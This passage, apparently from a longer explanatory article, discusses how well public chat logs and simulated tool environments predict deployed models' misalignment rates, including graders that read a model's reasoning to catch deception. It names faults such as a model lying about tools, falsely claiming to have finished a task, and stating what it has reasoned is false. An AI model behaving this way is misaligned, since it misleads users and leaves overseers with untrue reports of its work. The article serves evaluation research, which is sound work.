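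Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for spotting large problems but too unreliable for choosing between similar models.

Outsiders face another difficulty because companies usually keep a model's written reasoning private. The graders use this reasoning to detect deception, such as when a model states something it has just reasoned is false. Without it, the average error for deception and similar faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the increase was not statistically significant.

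WildChat is weakest for *agentic* work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. They identified six faults as the most closely connected to agentic work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour they tracked, since six of the eight are agentic. A separate statistical measure also showed significantly larger errors for agentic faults, so the weakness is probably real, though its size is unclear.

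Researchers can also use public conversations to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias. For 11 of the models, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, a testing tool made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. This is better evidence that the judge's preferences did not determine the order.

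### Simulating tools for coding agents

Agentic work is also difficult to simulate from private logs. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers. If an unreleased model repeated this work on live systems, it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same work and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

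The test used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. GPT-5.4 imitated the tools and judged the results, and the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the imitation based on its judgments. A different model or an experienced programmer might still have recognised that the work was simulated. The staff's tasks may also differ from those of outside customers.

### Failures too rare for the sample

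OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For severe but rarer failures, it still relies on selected difficult prompts and on experts who try to make the model misbehave, so Deployment Simulation supplements Challenging Prompts.

Importance sampling could extend the method to some rarer failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies a related idea to a model's replies, estimating how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. But if a new model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, old conversations may contain no requests that would expose the resulting faults, however developers sample them.

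Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million.
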